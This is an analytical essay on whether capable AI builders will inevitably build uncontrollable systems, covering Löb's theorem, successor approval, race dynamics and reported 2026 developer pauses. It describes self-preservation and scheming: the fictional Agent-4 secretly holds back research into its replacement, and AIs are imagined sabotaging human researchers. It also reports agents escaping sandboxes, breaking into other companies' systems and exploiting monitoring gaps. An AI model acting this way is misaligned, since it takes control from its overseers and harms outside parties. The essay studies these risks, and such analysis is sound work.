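The preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) describes a simple way to get a guarantee. A neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always finishes. A second program, the judge, then examines the output and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. For example, a judge could replace any recommended dose above 50 milligrams with "Ask a doctor". The system would then never recommend a larger dose, whatever the network computed, so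 this limit is a counterexample to premise 4.

The guarantee can disappear when a program runs the network repeatedly, as in AI agents, because the loop may never end and so never give the judge a final output to examine. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the system to stop after a set number of steps. A program could then in principle check whether the system is safe, though the counter does not itself make it safe.

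The halting problem can be solved in principle for any real computer, because its memory is finite and it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. One could simply wait to see which happens. In practice, the wait can be far too long. Even 100 bits of memory have 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and going through them at a billion steps a second could take 40 trillion years. Testing every input is also infeasible, since there are more possible 300-bit inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

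Building a system as the reply suggests also makes it less capable. The judge takes time to run, and its default answers are less useful than good ones. A system that must stop after a set time cannot take on longer tasks. Proofs about software also take a lot of work. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, spent about 20 person-years proving that fewer than 10,000 lines of code met their specification. The builder also still has no judge for a limit like "gives good advice".

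Moser and colleagues also show that a gate requiring proof of every improvement never accepts a false one but misses infinitely many real ones. Their theorem does not establish whether the missed improvements include the ones the builder most wants. Alfonseca and colleagues think the loss would be crippling, because programs simple enough to verify could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

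They may be right about such broad problems, but a program can be much stronger than its builder and still be easy to check. The program that searches 1.1 trillion rules in the guessing game is only a few lines long, and anyone who reads it can see that it only searches the list and stops at the end.

### Approving a successor

A builder that requires proof of safety runs into a difficulty when the system it builds also reasons by proof. Suppose the builder acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It cannot check all the successor's actions in advance without doing all the successor's thinking itself, so it needs a general argument: the successor takes only actions that T proves safe, and whatever T proves is true, so those actions are safe.

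The builder cannot prove the middle step. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if T can prove "If T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P itself. This holds for any statement P and any T that includes basic arithmetic. The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself, of the kind Gödel had invented:

1. Assume that T proves "If T proves P, then P."
2. Let S be the sentence "If T proves S, then P."
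3. If T proves S, it also proves that it has done so, since anyone can check a written proof. Putting these together gives a proof of P. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves "If T proves S, then T proves P."
4. Combining this with the assumption, T proves "If T proves S, then P." But that sentence is S, so T has proved S.
5. T therefore also proves that it proves S, and P follows.

If a formal system T could prove, for every statement P, that P is true if T proves it, then it could prove this for "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that 0 = 1. A consistent reasoner can therefore vouch only for conclusions it has already reached, which does not help with a successor built to reach new ones.

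Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares developed the subject in a 2015 technical report, *Vingean Reflection*. The title refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that a writer cannot predict exactly what a character much cleverer than himself would do. A builder cannot predict exactly what a much cleverer successor would do either, so it has to trust the successor on general grounds.

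One way around the obstacle is to give the successor weaker axioms. If the builder's axioms are T plus "Whatever T proves is true", it can approve a successor that uses only T. With a hundred such layers, it can approve a chain of a hundred successors, but each has weaker axioms than the one before, and the last can't approve another successor this way.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found constructions in which the chain never runs out, but these can create another problem. Suppose an agent has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button. It reasons that its successor will press the button tomorrow, so it doesn't need to press it today. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it.

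Limits on running time help here, as they did with the gate. If the successor may use only proofs of up to a million symbols, the builder can in principle vouch for any particular conclusion by examining every possible proof up to that length. This is far too slow to be practical unless the builder finds a shortcut.

A builder can also settle for probability rather than proof, as people do when they rely on calculators, colleagues and their own memories. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns in the long run to treat its own later probabilities as reliable. It is too slow to use, and nobody can tell in advance how long that learning will take. Still, it shows that Löb's theorem does not rule out reasonable confidence in a successor.

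None of the theorems in this section depends on learning efficiency. The prankster's program defeats any checker, however efficiently the checker's author learns. Better learning doesn't help a reasoner prove its own axioms sound either, because Löb's theorem limits what follows from the axioms, whatever the reasoner has experienced. If any of these results did prove control impossible, it would also apply to builders that learn inefficiently, and Towell would not need premise 1.

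## Whether such a builder would go ahead

A builder that accepts everything Towell says about control can still decline to build the machine. Premise 6 is that the builder will not decline, but Towell's essay shows at most that it could go ahead. An airline pilot can shut down both engines in mid-flight, but hardly any pilot will, and being good at flying doesn't mean that one must. Showing that a near-optimal builder will make a system it cannot control requires facts about its aims, its beliefs and its rivals. The stronger claim, that it must make one, requires a reason why no such builder could ever decline.

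Even a careful builder may go ahead because it wrongly believes it can control the machine, and nobody can fully test that belief before the machine exists.

### Goals, warnings and first failures

Chollet's formula does not include a learner's goals. Two builders could have the same score even if one cares most about staying in control and the other about finishing first. The orthogonality thesis is the general claim that almost any goal can go with any level of ability.

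Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with an experiment on small language models in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several models from scratch by the same procedure on nearly the same text. For one model, they made about 1 per cent of the text synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. They then asked the models thousands of questions, each offering two actions, one of them harmful but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. On the main set of questions, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time, and the model with the extra documents chose it 9 per cent of the time. The model with the extra documents scored at most 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of ability.

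One question told the model that it was designing its own successor and could either give the successor the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own. By Chollet's definition the training procedure is the learner, so the same learner produced models that answered such questions very differently. These were weak models answering hypothetical questions, and a model might act differently if it really had a successor to design. Still, it would be odd if efficiency determined whether a powerful builder would go ahead, when a small change in training text affected these models' answers so much.

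An efficient learner needs fewer warnings to become cautious, but it may still not get one in time. Suppose that dangerous projects produce four near misses for every disaster, in random order. A builder that learns its lesson from one near miss has an 80 per cent chance of learning it before the first disaster, while a builder that needs five has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Even the quickest learner therefore faces a 20 per cent chance that the disaster comes first. A builder that cannot survive the disaster learns nothing from it, and if such disasters give no warning, learning quickly gives no advantage.

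The builder could instead learn from small-scale experiments or other builders' accidents, and an efficient learner would get more out of these. But the weight it gives to a disaster nobody has seen depends on its priors. Leike and Hutter imagined an agent that would never try anything new because it was convinced that any departure from habit led to hell. If it were convinced instead that all novelty is harmless, it would try everything.

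### A machine with reason to fear its successor

The usual view is that an AI system with goals would improve itself as soon as it could, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues the opposite. According to Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the arguments that give people reason to fear a more capable AI give an AI the same reason to fear its successor. (He uses words like "fear" as metaphors for how such a system would act.)

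If an AI that makes paper clips builds a more capable AI with a different goal, such as collecting steel, the two will compete for resources. Copying its own goal into the new AI may not help. If the goal is "maximise the paper clips I make", "I" refers to a different machine in each copy, and the more capable machine has a reason to get rid of the other.

The AI could use a single measure of success for both systems, but training a system on a measure does not guarantee that it will come to pursue that measure. In one experiment Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a game where keys were scarce. When they put it in a game with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. The paper-clip maker might likewise have learned to value bending metal, while its successor, trained on the same measure, learned to value casting it. The maker would then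 consider the successor a failure even though it made more paper clips.

According to Salib, an AI will hesitate if it can recognize this danger before it can remove it. He thinks it will recognize the danger first, because most people can understand the danger, few can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody knows how to align a much more capable one. If alignment turned out to be easier than recognizing the danger, AI systems would improve themselves without pausing, but people would probably have solved alignment by then too. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems have any influence over it.

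This is a problem for Towell's argument because the better the case for premises 2 to 5, the stronger the builder's reason to make premise 6 false. A near-optimal builder that values control should see this quickly, and if it insists on proof, Löb's theorem gives it another reason for doubt.

But an AI might avoid making a rival by changing itself in small steps and undoing any step that altered its goals. In a shorter version of his paper for an online forum, Salib replies that once its goals had changed, the system would want to keep the new ones. It would have to predict the change beforehand, which he thinks may require reading its own parameters far better than anyone now can. The AI could let a saved copy of its old self decide whether to undo each step, but that copy would be a weaker system overseeing a stronger one. Pu and colleagues cite studies in which further training on harmless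 material weakened a model's safety, which is some evidence that such changes are a real danger.

A more serious difficulty is that the AI may solve the problem quickly. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of AI development, describes a system called Agent-4 whose aims differ from those of the company that made it. Agent-4 secretly holds back research that would lead to its replacement. Before it can build Agent-5, it must learn how to make Agent-5 loyal to it, and it starts with no better understanding of AI goals than people have. But in the ending in which the company races on, Agent-4 has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, and it hesitates for only a couple of months. It puts off working out what it really values and gives Agent-5 a single aim, to make the world safe for Agent-4.

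The story is a set of guesses, and it compares making them to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Still, it shows that Salib's argument may predict a delay rather than a refusal. It also shows that premise 1 matters little here, because Agent-4 in the story is a better AI researcher than any human but uses computation about 4,000 times less efficiently than a human brain.

An AI may also have to choose between building a risky successor and being replaced by a riskier one. Suppose it thinks that a successor it could build has a 40 per cent chance of sharing its goals. Building that successor would be foolish if people would otherwise leave the AI alone, but it would be the better choice if they planned to replace the AI next month with a model that had a 5 per cent chance of sharing its goals.

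Salib considers another response to replacement, in which the few AI systems capable of improving themselves cooperate to hold back human researchers, by sabotage if necessary. This might prevent a stronger system from appearing, but people would already have lost control of the systems doing the sabotage.

Salib's argument applies only to systems with goals of their own, and he accepts that people might use AI tools without goals to build stronger AI. He put forward the first version in May 2023, when no AI could do much research. Three years later, Conitzer, as an ordinary user, gave an AI system one short instruction to train the largest language model it could, and it did the whole job. When asked to improve the result, it became quite "excited", as he puts it, and tried all sorts of changes. The new model was far too weak to threaten the one that made it, so this is a poor test of whether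 an AI would be afraid of what it built. But an AI that builds whatever people ask for will not slow them down.

### Two builders and a flammable house

A builder that would decline if alone may go ahead because it has a rival. Conitzer models this as a game between two builders, each deciding whether to start a process in which AI systems design their own successors. Starting is worth 1 to the builder that does so, but it causes expected damage of r, which both builders suffer equally. If both start, the expected damage is 2r.

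The table gives the results for one of the two builders. In the last row, the damage is the same whether one builder starts or both do.

| Damage, r | Both start | Only you start | Only your rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1.5, not doubled | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

When r is 0.25, both builders start and both gain. When r is 0.75, each does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is how people often describe the race to build AI. When r is 1.5 and the damage adds up, starting harms even the builder that starts, so a builder that understands the game stays out.

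The last row fits a danger like human extinction, which can happen only once. A builder does best to hold back if its rival does, but if the rival has started, the damage is coming anyway and the builder may as well collect the benefit. Both holding back and both going ahead are therefore stable outcomes. Conitzer compares this to two tenants of a duplex that may be built of extremely flammable material. Neither would light a candle if the other didn't, but if one is already burning candles, the other loses nothing more by enjoying some too.

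He finds it strange that anyone would end up there, and suggests it could happen gradually. The tenants used to burn tiny candles, which did no harm. When the shop had only huge ones left, each still expected the other to light them. AI companies are similarly used to everyone going ahead.

The same two near-optimal builders, with the same abilities and estimate of the danger, could therefore both go ahead or both hold back. This refutes the claim that such builders must go ahead, though a builder might well go ahead if it expects its rival to.

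The game also assumes that the builders know r. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a group concerned with AI safety that tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. One member refused to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others' suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concludes that people do not yet understand the risks well enough to call the process safe.

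### Many builders

When there are several builders, one may go ahead even if all of them mean well and most judge the danger correctly. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. Each builder estimates whether the project would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains some random error. Because any builder can go ahead alone, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate.

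If each of N builders independently has a probability p of going ahead, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If ten builders decide independently and each is 10 per cent likely to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. With twenty builders, it is about 88 per cent. But if the ten builders all relied on the same evidence and judged it in the same way, they would all go ahead or all hold back, and the chance would be 10 per cent.

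Learning efficiency does affect premise 6 here, because better learners should make smaller errors from the same evidence. Suppose the project's true value is −1, meaning it does harm, and the builders' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each builder then has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the project worthwhile, and with ten builders the chance that at least one goes ahead is 82 per cent. If better learning halves the standard deviation, that chance falls to 21 per cent. Near-optimal builders would therefore be safer than mediocre ones, provided they all wanted the same thing. The model leaves out greed and ambition, which would raise the chance again.

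Bostrom and his co-authors propose that builders in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. For example, they could hold a vote, though this works only if the losers accept the result. If each of ten builders independently has a 10 per cent chance of favouring the project, the chance that at least six favour it is about 1 in 7,000.

One objection is that many good things began with someone who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves and admit that their principle might not have improved history on the whole. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply to the objection that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than the failures. For every famous maverick there may be several people like Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting and started a plague.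 The two sides disagree about whether acting alone does more good than harm, but Premise 6 requires only that somebody will act alone, which both can accept.

### Technologies that people have held back

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The pause held for less than a year, until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the research.

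Restraint over heritable gene editing, which makes changes that a child can pass on to its own children, has not held completely. At a summit in 2015, leading scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to try it before safety questions were settled and there was broad public agreement. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and a third child followed. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Many other laboratories had the necessary tools and did not use them this way, so the restraint worked fairly well, though it failed once, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

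In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to make mirror cells, warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and urged researchers not to create them. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to recognise it. The warning has so far been a weak test of restraint, because nobody was close to making such bacteria when it was published, and it is easier to give up something that is still years away and has no customers.

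AI differs from all three in ways that make restraint harder. Each version is useful and profitable, and a company cannot easily tell which version will be the first it cannot control. When restraint failed in gene editing, He Jiankui's experiment affected three children and their families, and the rest of the world could condemn it and carry on. If a single uncontrolled AI system could do irreparable harm, restraint would have to work every time.

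### What AI developers did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is that one company's pause does little to reduce the danger if others continue. That may be correct for a single company, but if every company follows it, none will be the first to stop.

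OpenAI paused more than once, and its first recorded pause of the year was small. It had built a model to work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the usual tests had missed. OpenAI reported in July that it had cut off access, written new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. Trial and correction worked in this case because people were watching the model and the failure was small.

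A bigger failure followed between 11 and 13 July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The builder therefore did not know for about a week that its agents had escaped, and could not correct them in time.

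OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools, and extended the monitoring. Staff are expected to stop an activity if the new system raises a serious alarm about it and they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

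These sacrifices are evidence against the idea that developers will press on whatever happens. But the large training run restarted on 28 August, and the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending it against other models. It would then be relying on the kind of helper that is unavailable if premise 5 is true.

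On 20 September a research model gained limited, unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after what The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes as a security overhaul. During the pause the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. It reported finding no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is reassuring but does not rule out routes that take more effort.

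METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, also found weaknesses when they reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it relies on, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

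In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. A company can therefore decline to release a system it doubts it can control, even with competitors close behind. However, premise 6 is about building such a system, and OpenAI had already built this one.

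Some leaders of AI companies want everyone to slow down. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators whatever others did, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Coordination, unlike bringing in evaluators, requires other companies to agree, and those that see no need for a slowdown may refuse.

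Developers repeatedly failed to control their systems during the year and returned to work within weeks each time, which supports Towell's side. His critics can point out that the developers noticed the failures, stopped, and regained enough control to continue. People could still switch these systems off, so they were not beyond control in Towell's sense, and the record shows how these companies treat systems they control imperfectly. It suggests that they would move on to stronger systems before anyone had shown that their methods would still work.

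This evidence cannot show what a near-optimal builder would do, because nobody has shown that any of these companies is near-optimal. OpenAI tightened its security after the July break-in, but a model still got onto the internet in September. A more efficient learner might have drawn a broader lesson from the break-in and prevented the September incident. But it would still have had the same competitors, and learning faster does not change the numbers in Conitzer's table.
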